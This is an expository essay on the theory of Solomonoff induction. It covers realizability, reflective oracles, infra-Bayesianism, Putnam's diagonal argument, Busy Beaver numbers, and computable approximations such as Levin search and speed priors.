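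A forecaster can also predict observations perfectly while being wrong about a hidden quantity. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high in a room at 20 degrees, and the forecaster considers only hypotheses on which thermometers are accurate. The forecaster becomes certain that the room is at 22 degrees and predicts the next reading perfectly. If the list had included hypotheses with faulty thermometers, the readings still couldn't have identified the fault, but the forecaster would have remained unsure of the room's temperature.

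Beliefs about causes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two lamps always go on and off together because one switch controls both. A forecaster who considers only "the left lamp controls the right" and "the right lamp controls the left" will predict the lamps without error. Neither hypothesis helps someone who wants to turn off the right lamp by unscrewing the left one.

This last example involves an action, and the guarantees for actions are weaker. The standard model is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that uses the Solomonoff prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability. The results about its predictions still hold, but the results about its rewards assume that the environment is on the list.

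### When the world contains the reasoner

The assumption that the true world is on M's list fails whenever that world contains a reasoner using M. M is not computable, so neither is such a world, and no program on the list describes it. If two such reasoners met, each would face something outside its own hypothesis space. Demski and Garrabrant think this matters more than the possibility of strange physics. A real reasoner is part of the world and smaller than it, and a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the reasoner, which would be as large as the reasoner itself. The ideal reasoner avoids this problem only because it is larger than everything it models.

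*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how delicate it is to get the truth onto a reasoner's list. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, including one that never defects first. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, the best reply is also one of them, so each player's list contains the strategy the other will actually use.

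If we now add tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on the list. We could add that reply too, but Meulemans and colleagues explain why the additions don't end. Adding a strategy to one player's list changes that player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may be missing from the other player's list. Adding it there changes the other player's best reply in turn. We need a list that already contains the best replies of reasoners who use that same list.

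### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

A reflective oracle makes such a list possible. It answers questions of the form "Does program T, on input x, print 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Some programs never print anything, and the oracle can then assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily.

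The random answers avoid the contradiction that a perfect halting checker would run into. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the rules allow any answer.

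Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure builds larger and larger tables of provisional answers. The kth table covers the first k questions, to a precision of 2<sup>−k</sup>, and a computer can check it for contradictions by running the programs involved for k steps. If no larger table is consistent with the current one, the procedure goes back and changes an earlier answer. It returns to any given stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles. No program can use the oracle to solve the halting problem, because the random answers remove too much information.

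Given such an oracle, the average over all programs that can consult it is itself a program that can consult it. The best strategy for an agent that uses this average as its beliefs is also such a program. The class of these programs therefore includes every computable environment, as well as computable environments that contain other reasoners of the same kind, possibly with different priors. This solves a general form of the grain-of-truth problem.

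Having the truth on their lists does not ensure that agents play well. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. Leike and colleagues describe a case in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better. But each player has what they call a *dogmatic prior*, under which any departure from the routine will almost certainly bring zero reward forever, so neither ever tries anything else. Their lists contain the truth and they accurately forecast what they see, but they never learn what would have happened if they had acted differently.

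The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The agent then experiments enough to correct a dogmatic prior. If all the agents do this, the chance that each is playing a nearly best reply to the others approaches 1, even if they don't know at first what game they are in.

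### Treating one's own actions as data

A simpler idea is to keep the ordinary Solomonoff prior and use it to predict the agent's own actions as well as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Its actions come from a process harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list, so none of them is true of the combined record of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

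In one very simple environment, each observation repeats the agent's last action. This is the copying problem again, with actions as the odd bits. By the result of Lattimore and colleagues, the agent's forecasts for the observations never converge to certainty on some sequence of actions, so the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI, which treats its actions as given and predicts only the observations, keeps that probability above a fixed positive value. Normalizing the joint prior prevents this failure in every deterministic environment that keeps producing observations. Whether it does so in random environments is an open question.

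Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it is hard to say how much this failure matters, because the agent chooses its own actions and may never produce the damaging sequence. They regard the version of AIXI with reflective oracles as an excellent approach that deserves more attention, partly because a program can approximate it. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

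Meulemans and colleagues also have agents predict their own actions, but they enlarge the hypothesis space to include the agents themselves. Their device, the *reflective universal inductor*, answers queries about one particular prior, a weighted average over programs that can query the device. They prove that it exists. In any world that one of these programs generates, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, including those of other agents' actions.

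A reflective oracle takes the probability of programs that never answer and assigns it arbitrarily to 0 or 1, which can affect the forecasts. The reflective universal inductor leaves that probability out, as M does. But the inductor requires all the agents to share one prior, and each program to fix a limit on its questions before it prints each bit. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

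An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of such an agent. Each copy expects the other to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. The standard analysis treats the other player's choice as fixed and recommends defecting. Decision theorists have long disputed whether cooperating is rational here, and the convergence theorem doesn't resolve the dispute.

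These constructions put the truth back on the list when the world contains other ideal reasoners, by giving the reasoner and the world access to the same uncomputable device. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and still know all the consequences of their beliefs. A person has the opposite difficulty, because the world contains far more than they can model.

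### Using a set of distributions

Another approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, lets a hypothesis leave some questions unanswered. Vanessa Kosoy is the theory's main developer, and Wyeth and Hutter count her work among the more extreme departures from the standard framework. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "each even bit repeats the bit before it" is the set of all distributions with that property, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd bits. The true source belongs to this set even if no program generates the odd bits, so the hypothesis is true although it is incomplete.

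The reasoner works out each action's expected value under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, then picks the action with the highest such value. In the copying example, a bet on an even bit is safe because every distribution in the set gives the same prediction for it. The reasoner turns down any bet on an odd bit that could lose money, because the bet loses under some distribution in the set.

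The same method helps with the two wrong coins. Suppose the worst-case reasoner considers every coin that lands heads between 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, and a ticket pays £1 if the next toss is heads. The actual coin is fair, so the ticket is worth 50p. When the Bayesian forecaster is nearly sure of the 2/3 hypothesis, they will pay 66p for the ticket and lose 16p on average. The worst-case reasoner will pay no more than 33p, so they never lose on average.

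The drawback is that the same reasoner is cautious enough to turn down the ticket at 40p, which would have gained 10p on average. The set also has to contain the true probability. If the coin lands heads only a fifth of the time, even 33p is too much. So infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability without removing it. This still helps, because it is much easier to be right about a range of probabilities than about an exact one.

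Learning is also more complicated. If the reasoner only updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, they may abandon halfway through a plan that they had correctly judged best at the start. In Kosoy's theory, the reasoner avoids this by also tracking how well the plan would have done if the observations had been different.

Solomonoff's prior is a semimeasure, so it already leaves some probability unassigned. On the toy machine, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. We can read the missing quarter as the chance that no bit arrives. Wyeth and Hutter have proposed, in separate work, that we could equally well read it as ignorance. The probability of a 0 is then anything from 1/2 to 3/4, and that of a 1 is anything from 1/4 to 1/2.

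A ticket that pays £1 if the first bit is 0 is worth 50p on both readings, since under ignorance the worst case is that the missing quarter of the probability goes to 1. The readings give different results for a bet that costs £1 if the first bit is 1. Its expected cost is 25p if the missing quarter is the probability that no bit arrives, but 50p in the worst case if the missing quarter represents ignorance.

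The ignorance reading also makes M's failure on copied bits look less serious. At the steps where M fails, the missing probability is large and the probability of the wrong bit is close to zero. The range for the correct bit therefore extends almost to 1, so M's forecast is vague but not badly wrong. But this vagueness depends little on whether the truth is on the list. The toy machine's missing quarter would be the same size whether or not the world was computable.

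## What it means to list every hypothesis

The ideal reasoner gives some weight to every program, so its hypothesis space is a list of all programs. "Listing every hypothesis" could mean that this list exists, that some program could print it, that someone can work out what each entry predicts, or that someone can recognize an entry as a theory about emeralds or planets. A person with pencil and paper can start writing out the list, but no computer can work out what all the entries predict, and the formal theory doesn't cover recognizing what an entry is about.

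### A list that anyone can begin

The list of programs, shortest first, starts 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000. There are only 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, so every string has a definite place in the order and the list is complete.

No list can contain every infinite bit sequence. Given any list, we can describe a sequence whose first bit differs from the first entry's first bit, whose second bit differs from the second entry's second bit, and so on. This sequence differs from every entry, so it is missing from the list. Since every program can be put on a single list, most infinite sequences have no program that prints them.

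Someone who writes one string a second would finish all the strings of up to 20 bits in 24 days, and all those of up to 30 bits in 68 years. Finishing all those of up to 58 bits would take longer than the universe has existed. A computer that prints a billion strings a second would get only about 30 bits further in the same time, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings.

A set is *computably enumerable* if some program can print its members one after another, leaving none out. Some sets are not, such as the set of programs that never halt. We can print the programs that do halt by running more and more programs in parallel and printing each one when it stops. This is slow, but it reaches every program eventually. If we could also print all the programs that never halt, we could take any program and wait to see which list it appeared on. That would solve the halting problem, which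 is impossible, so no program can print the second list.

### Programs that always print another bit

To get a prediction from a program on the list of all programs, we run it until it prints the next bit, but some programs never print one. A list of only the programs that always print another bit would be more useful, but we can't identify those programs by watching them run. Watching a program for any finite time can't confirm that it will always print another bit, and a long wait doesn't show that it won't, because the next bit may just take longer to compute.

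There is no cleverer method either. Suppose some program could print a complete list of the programs that always print another bit, and the list began like this:

| Position | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

We could then write a program called Diagonal. To produce its nth bit, Diagonal finds the nth program on the list, runs it until its nth bit appears, and prints the opposite. The bits in bold are 0100, so Diagonal starts with 1011. It never gets stuck, because every program on the list keeps printing. Diagonal therefore belongs on the list, say at position k. But then its kth bit would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no program can print such a list. Adding Diagonal to an incomplete list wouldn't complete it, because the same construction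 would then produce another missing program.

The construction leads to no contradiction for the list of *all* programs. Diagonal is on that list too, at some position k. If it gets as far as its kth bit, it must wait for its own output of that bit, so it stops printing, like other programs on the list. Sterkenburg presents Levin's version of the theory as an attempt to avoid the contradiction in this way.

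So we can have a list that a program can print, or a list on which every entry always gives a prediction, but not a complete list with both properties:

| | All programs | Programs that always print another bit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a complete list exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a program print it? | Yes | No |
| Does running an entry always give its next bit? | No | Yes |

The same choice arises for hypotheses that give probabilities. No program can print a complete list of the computable measures. One of the models in Solomonoff's 1964 paper was an average over these measures, and he noted that it was not computable. Levin widened the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Under a semimeasure, the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself, and the values need only be approximable from below by a program. A program can list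 these semimeasures because it can list the monotone machines that produce them. Their average, M, also belongs to the class, unlike the average of the computable measures.

Leaving the programs that stop printing out of the prior makes it harder to compute. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter show that on at least one universal machine, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable, so no program can produce guesses that settle on its values.

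### Recognizing a theory

The list includes a program that calculates planetary orbits from general relativity. Nothing distinguishes it from the strings around it, and a person could copy it out without learning anything about gravity. Whether it is about gravity at all depends on how someone has encoded the observations. Neth gives the example of the stock market, whose state we could write as a string of bits in many ways.

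Even very simple hypotheses can be hard to recognize. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, printing 0 for each one that is the sum of two primes and 1 for each one that isn't. It always prints another bit, and we can work out any bit we like. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the program is equivalent to the hypothesis "every bit is 0", but we would have to prove the conjecture to know this.

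No general method can identify every program that prints only 0s. For any program P, we can write another that prints a 0 for each step P takes and switches to 1s if P halts. Someone who could always tell whether the second program prints only 0s could solve the halting problem.

Solomonoff's method makes predictions without anyone having to identify a scientific theory first. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, quotes Solomonoff's aim to "bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws" and predict directly from past data. Hilary Putnam, writing about Carnap's programme, thought it implausible that any rule could get from observations to good predictions without a "detour" through theory. He also proved that no such rule could be both universal and computable.

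### Putnam's contrary sequence

Putnam published the argument in 1963. He interpreted Carnap's inductive logic as a design for a "universal learning machine" and set two conditions for one. If the data follow a computable pattern, the machine's probability for the pattern's next bit must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there, because human methods of inquiry would discover the pattern sooner or later. The machine's forecasts must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow its method. (Putnam's own version of the second condition was slightly weaker.)

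Given any forecaster whose forecasts are computable, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the forecaster's probability that the next bit is 1. If this is above 1/2, we make the next bit 0, and otherwise we make it 1. The sequence is a computable pattern, because a program can calculate the forecasts and use them to print it. But the forecaster never gives the bit that arrives a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first condition.

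The construction is easy to carry out on simple forecasters:

| Forecaster | Contrary sequence | Probabilities given to the bits that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule of succession | 101010… | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, … |
| "Every bit is 1" (prior 1/10) and a fair coin (prior 9/10) | 011111… | 0.45, then 1/2 every time |
| The toy machine whose program 00 prints 0s | 111011… | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, then 1/2 every time |

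A person would soon see the pattern in each of these. The contrary sequence for a more sophisticated forecaster may look random, but a program not much longer than the forecaster's own can still print it.

If a program can calculate a probability only to a chosen precision, it may never be able to tell how the probability compares with 1/2 when the true value is exactly 1/2. We can get round this by calculating the probability to within 0.05 and comparing that estimate with 1/2 instead. The forecaster then never gives the bit that arrives a probability above 0.55, so it still loses at least 0.86 bits in every round.

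With exact comparisons, the forecaster loses at least a million bits over the first million rounds. If the forecaster's program has 1,000 bits, the program for the contrary sequence needs only those bits and a few more instructions, so M's total loss is not much more than 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. M is not computable, because if it were, we could build a contrary sequence for M itself. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>, but by dominance that probability cannot fall below the fixed weight of the program that prints the sequence.

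Carnap replied that an inductive method need not learn every computable pattern. He would consider only laws that make each observation depend on a fixed number of the observations just before it. This excludes one of Putnam's examples, in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam's position seems stronger, because if 1s appeared at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and 0s everywhere else, many people would come to expect a 1 at position 17.

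Putnam also claimed that scientists have a method that escapes his proof. They propose hypotheses over time and accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that the hard part is producing the proposals. If a program generates them, the program and the method together make a computable forecaster, which fails on some contrary sequence. If no program could generate them, Carnap's methods should be allowed the same outside help. Sterkenburg adds that Bayesian forecasters can likewise learn any computable pattern that someone has put on their list.

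This objection seems right. If a person's forecasts follow a computable rule, there is a computable sequence on which that person never learns to predict the next bit. So Putnam's proof gives people no advantage over computers unless human invention is uncomputable, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

### Approaching the ideal forecast

A program can still approach M's values from below, but a forecast is one value of M divided by another. The program's estimates of both values rise as it runs, so their ratio can rise or fall.

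The toy machine shows this happening. After the data 000, the forecast for another 0 is M(0000) ÷ M(000). Suppose the outputs appear in this order:

| Latest output | Estimate of M(000) | Estimate of M(0000) | Forecast for another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 00 prints its third 0 | 8/32 | 0 | 0 |
| Program 00 prints its fourth 0 | 8/32 | 8/32 | 1 |
| Input 11000 copies out 000 | 9/32 | 8/32 | 0.89 |
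| Program 10000 prints its third 0 | 10/32 | 8/32 | 0.80 |
| Program 10000 prints its fourth 0 | 10/32 | 9/32 | 0.90 |
| Input 110000 copies out 0000 | 10/32 | 9.5/32 | 0.95 |

We know that 0.95 is final because the toy machine has no other programs that could print 000. On a universal machine, some programs are always still running, and any of them might yet print the data and change the forecast.

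Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can approach M's forecasts from below. Their proof uses the sequences of copied bits on which M fails to learn the copying. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, close to Putnam's original argument. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to estimate, in parallel, the forecast for another 1 after runs of 1s of every length. M learns the pattern "every bit is 1", so after some run the forecast must exceed 1/2. Since the estimates only rise towards the true values, we would eventually find a run whose estimate had passed 1/2, and we would then know that the forecast had too.

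We follow that run with a 0, then add 1s until the forecast for another 1 again exceeds 1/2. This must eventually happen because "these bits, then 1s forever" is also a computable pattern. We then add another 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's forecasts must converge to the correct bits. But infinitely often, M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 just before a 0 arrives. This contradiction shows that no program can approach the forecasts from below.

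The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter use the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that approximates them. We can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, but we don't know how close that answer is to the true forecast.

Being able to approximate M does not give a forecaster M's guarantee, because in practice the forecaster has to stop approximating before the next bit arrives. Sterkenburg points out that this leaves two possibilities. If a program can decide when to stop, the stopped forecasts are computable, and Putnam's construction produces a computable pattern they never learn. If no program can decide, the forecaster's method includes a step that nobody can carry out by following rules.

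### Giving the computer more power

If a computer had a device that correctly determined whether any given ordinary program halts, it could calculate M's forecasts to any precision. This is because the limit-computable quantities are exactly those that a computer can calculate with such a device.

But the same computer could carry out Putnam's construction against M, by working out M's forecast at each step and printing a bit that M does not favour. No ordinary program prints this sequence, so M has no guarantee of learning it. We could extend the list to include every program that uses the device. But the device can't solve the halting problem for these programs, because the Contrary program that defeats an ordinary halting checker also works when both programs can use the device.

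Calculating forecasts from the extended list would thus require a stronger device, and programs that used it could print sequences missing from the list. Sterkenburg shows that this problem recurs at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, the standard ranking of increasingly powerful devices of this kind.

Reflective oracles avoid the regress because they may answer at random, so a source that uses one to contradict a reasoner's forecasts becomes as random as a coin flip. This gets around Putnam's construction, but the reasoner still needs an oracle that no ordinary program can replace.

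### Running every small machine

No general method can determine what every program does, but people have made much progress with very small programs. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. An instruction can write either symbol, move left or right, and go to any of the five states, which gives 20 options. It can also write either symbol and halt, which gives two more. With 22 options for each of the ten instructions, 22<sup>10</sup> such machines are possible, or 26,559,922,791,424.

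In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues surveyed every Turing machine of one small size to estimate the probabilities of short strings. They used symmetries to avoid running many of the machines and filtered out some that obviously never halt. Running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines that halted produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. Among the seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most common, while 1110100 was among the rarest.

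The share of halting machines that produce a string estimates the chance that a random program prints exactly that string and halts. This chance is related to M but differs from it, because M also counts programs that go on printing after the string. By Levin's coding theorem, the same share also gives an estimate of the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant.

Nobody knew at the time how long to wait for a five-state machine to halt. Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped each machine after 500 steps, about 4.6 times the longest run of any four-state machine that halts. As a check, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for 5,000 steps and found only 50 that halted after step 500. They then fitted a curve to the running times and estimated the chance that a halting machine takes more than 500 steps at about 6 × 10<sup>−173</sup>. That estimate can't be right, because the sample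 contained 50 such machines.

The sample itself is a better guide, and it suggests that the cut-off missed up to 1.75 in every 100 million halting machines, not counting any that run for more than 5,000 steps. This error hardly affects the common strings, but it is about fifteen times the frequency of the rarest strings in the survey, so their ranking is doubtful.

The choice of machine is a more serious problem. Soler-Toscano and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large and can greatly affect short strings. They find it reassuring that four-state and five-state machines rank strings similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But all these machines have the same basic design. Their agreement shows that the ranking is fairly stable as states are added to that design, but it is little evidence of how machines of another design would rank the strings.

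In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. These values are called *Busy Beaver numbers*. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can calculate S(n) for every n.

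The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration completed the proof in 2024 and described it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). The collaboration reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines by filling in each machine's instructions only when it needed them, so that machines differing only in instructions they never use count as one. It then proved whether each of these machines halts, and the proof-checking program Coq verified the work.

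General-purpose methods dealt with all but 13 of the machines, and each of those needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before settling into a repeating pattern, so no one could have found the pattern by simulating it.

The six-state case is still unsolved. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, 608 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Contributors have used AI much more than they did for five states, according to the same page. Whether one of the six-state machines, Antihydra, halts depends on how a certain sequence of numbers behaves. This question resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when we repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Probabilistic arguments strongly suggest that Antihydra runs forever, but they don't prove it.

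The longest-running six-state machine known to halt was discovered in June 2025. It runs for more steps than a tower of 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 10s. The height of this second tower is a tower of about eight 10s. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes such numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

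Somewhat larger machines can encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that the machine never halts. A new proof can always settle a particular case, but it may need more than the standard axioms of set theory. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in those axioms. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, the axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so they cannot determine S(748) either.

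M's forecasts depend on the same questions. One program on its list prints the data so far, then searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints a 1 if it finds such a number. Its weight adds to the probability that the next bit is 1 only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another program searches for a contradiction in set theory instead. Such programs have very little weight, but the exact forecast includes all of them.

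A faster computer would reach good estimates of M sooner, but we still could not know how good they were. If a program could calculate how long to wait until the estimate for any string was within a given distance of the true value, we could wait that long, and M would be computable. Because M is not computable, the necessary waiting times exceed any limit that a program can calculate, as the Busy Beaver numbers do. The ideal reasoner uses the exact values of M from the start, which no person or computer could calculate, however fast or long they worked.

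## What survives when the ideal is cut to finite means

Solomonoff recommended his prior even though he accepted that nobody could compute it. In 1997 he wrote that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", a remark that both Neth and Sterkenburg quote. On this view, a bounded reasoner should approximate the prior as closely as time and memory allow.

Defenders sometimes compare approximating Solomonoff induction to playing chess. Perfect play is well defined because in principle we could search every continuation to the end of the game, though no computer could ever finish. Programs that look some moves ahead and estimate the rest still play superbly, and one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997. The comparison is limited because we can test a chess program by playing against it, but nobody can measure how far a forecast is from M's. Different ways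 of approximating M also leave out different hypotheses.

### Limits on length and time

The most direct approximation is to run every program up to a certain length for a limited number of steps. The weights of the programs that fit the data add up to an estimate of M, which rises towards the true value as we raise both limits.

The work grows quickly. Suppose each program gets a million steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

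| Longest program | Time to run them all |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 35 minutes |
| 40 bits | 70 years |
| 60 bits | 73 million years |

A bounded forecaster excludes programs that are too long or too slow. If the limits are fixed, irregular data will eventually rule out every remaining program. On the toy machine, a 20-bit copying program can hold only 18 bits of data, so the forecaster has no hypotheses left after the 19th bit of an irregular string.

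Zimmermann and Cremers's *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* describes a forecaster that raises its limits on program length and running time as data come in. After n bits, it considers every program of up to n bits. It discards programs that print a wrong bit and suspends those that run out of time. A suspended program can return if it catches up under a later, longer time limit, but each return halves its weight.

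The difficulty is deciding how fast to raise the time limit. If a program takes longer and longer over each bit and the limit grows too slowly, the program stays suspended forever. No computable schedule is fast enough for every program that keeps printing. Zimmermann and Cremers's forecaster sets its schedule by searching the theorems of some axiom system for proofs that a particular function has a value for every whole number. It can safely use any such function as a time limit, and at each step it uses the one it has found that allows the most time.

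They prove that this forecaster learns a sequence if the axioms can establish such a limit on the running time of at least one program that prints it. Stronger axioms therefore give a forecaster that learns more sequences. But very weak axioms are enough if the source takes at most some fixed multiple of n steps to print n bits. A limit of n<sup>2</sup> steps eventually exceeds any such multiple, and even weak axioms prove that n<sup>2</sup> always has a value.

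So a computable forecaster can learn every computable sequence that arrives at a steady pace. This is consistent with Putnam's diagonal argument, because a program that prints the contrary sequence must calculate the forecaster's prediction before each bit, and those predictions take longer and longer to calculate. Zimmermann and Cremers think a steady pace is a natural assumption about the world, and add that we could guarantee it by recording a clock tick in the data whenever time passes without a new bit.

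This result traces the incomputability of Solomonoff induction to the forecaster's ignorance of how long the source has worked on each bit. It covers only deterministic sources, though, and the method is computable but far from practical, since after 100 bits the forecaster has about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs to consider.

### Levin search

Giving every program the same time is wasteful because most of the time goes to long programs, which have little weight. In 1973 Levin published a way to divide the time in proportion to weight. Solomonoff adapted this method to prediction in a 2009 chapter, *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications*.

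The search starts with a small time budget T. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of T × 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to no more than T. If no program has predicted the data well enough by the end of the round, the search doubles T and starts again.

Suppose a good program has ℓ bits and needs time t. It finishes in the first round whose budget is at least t × 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. Since budgets double, that budget is less than 2 × t × 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. All the rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one, so the whole search takes less than 4 × t × 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. Programs that never halt can't block the search, because each gets only its share of a round's budget.

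The problem is that the factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> grows so quickly with program length. For a program that runs for one second, t × 2<sup>ℓ</sup> is 12 days if the program has 20 bits, 35,000 years if it has 40, and 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years if it has 100. With a budget of one year, a one-second program can have at most 24 bits, and a one-millisecond program at most 34.

Solomonoff's remedy was to change the machine between problems. After solving one problem, the system adds the useful parts of the solution to its programming language as new instructions, which makes similar solutions shorter. If such instructions cut a 100-bit program to 20 bits, the search time falls from more than the age of the universe to weeks. The method shifts the work to finding the right instructions. For that, the system needs a series of problems, each only slightly harder than the ones before, and Solomonoff lists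 designing good training sequences among the open tasks.

### Charging for time

Levin search can also be turned into a prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber did this in 2002 with his *speed prior*, which gives less probability to strings that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduce a variant that is easier to explain. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of

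2<sup>−ℓ</sup> ÷ t

Doubling a program's running time has the same effect on its weight as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024,000 steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 1,000.

Every program that prints the data still counts, but slow ones count for less. The strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. As the data accumulate, programs much slower than the fastest correct one contribute almost nothing.

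Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data and needs n<sup>2</sup> steps for the first n bits. M's total loss never exceeds 100 bits, while the variant's can reach 100 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits. That limit is about 140 bits after a million bits of data and keeps rising slowly, but the extra loss is small for that much data. If the program instead needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the limit is 100 + n bits, which is worse than always forecasting 1/2, since that loses only n bits.

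The guarantee therefore covers patterns that a program can print in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's original prior also learns polynomial-time patterns, but it penalizes program length twice as heavily, with weights of roughly 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> ÷ t. A program that reproduces coin tosses has to read every toss as input, so n tosses reduce its weight by a factor of 2<sup>2n</sup> instead of 2<sup>n</sup>. For this reason, Filan and colleagues suspect that their result for random sources fails for Schmidhuber's prior.

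The two priors also differ in how long they take to compute to a given relative accuracy:

| Prior | Upper limit for any data | Upper limit for data from a polynomial-time pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | exponential | polynomial |
| The variant | doubly exponential | exponential |

Exponential time is roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and doubly exponential time is roughly 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>, so the prior with the better guarantee takes much longer to compute.

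Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all data, for the reason Putnam identified. If one were, its contrary sequence would be a polynomial-time pattern, and the prior is supposed to learn all such patterns. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose a power of n beforehand, and it is not guaranteed to learn patterns that need a higher power.

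### Shrinking the list until the sum is easy

*Context-tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995 as a method of data compression, gives up universality by considering only hypotheses in which the next bit depends on just the last few bits. Each hypothesis is a tree of questions about those bits. The first question is whether the last bit was 0 or 1, the next concerns the bit before that, and so on to the end of each branch. Each branch ends in an unknown probability that the next bit is 1, which the forecaster estimates from what followed the same recent bits earlier in the data.

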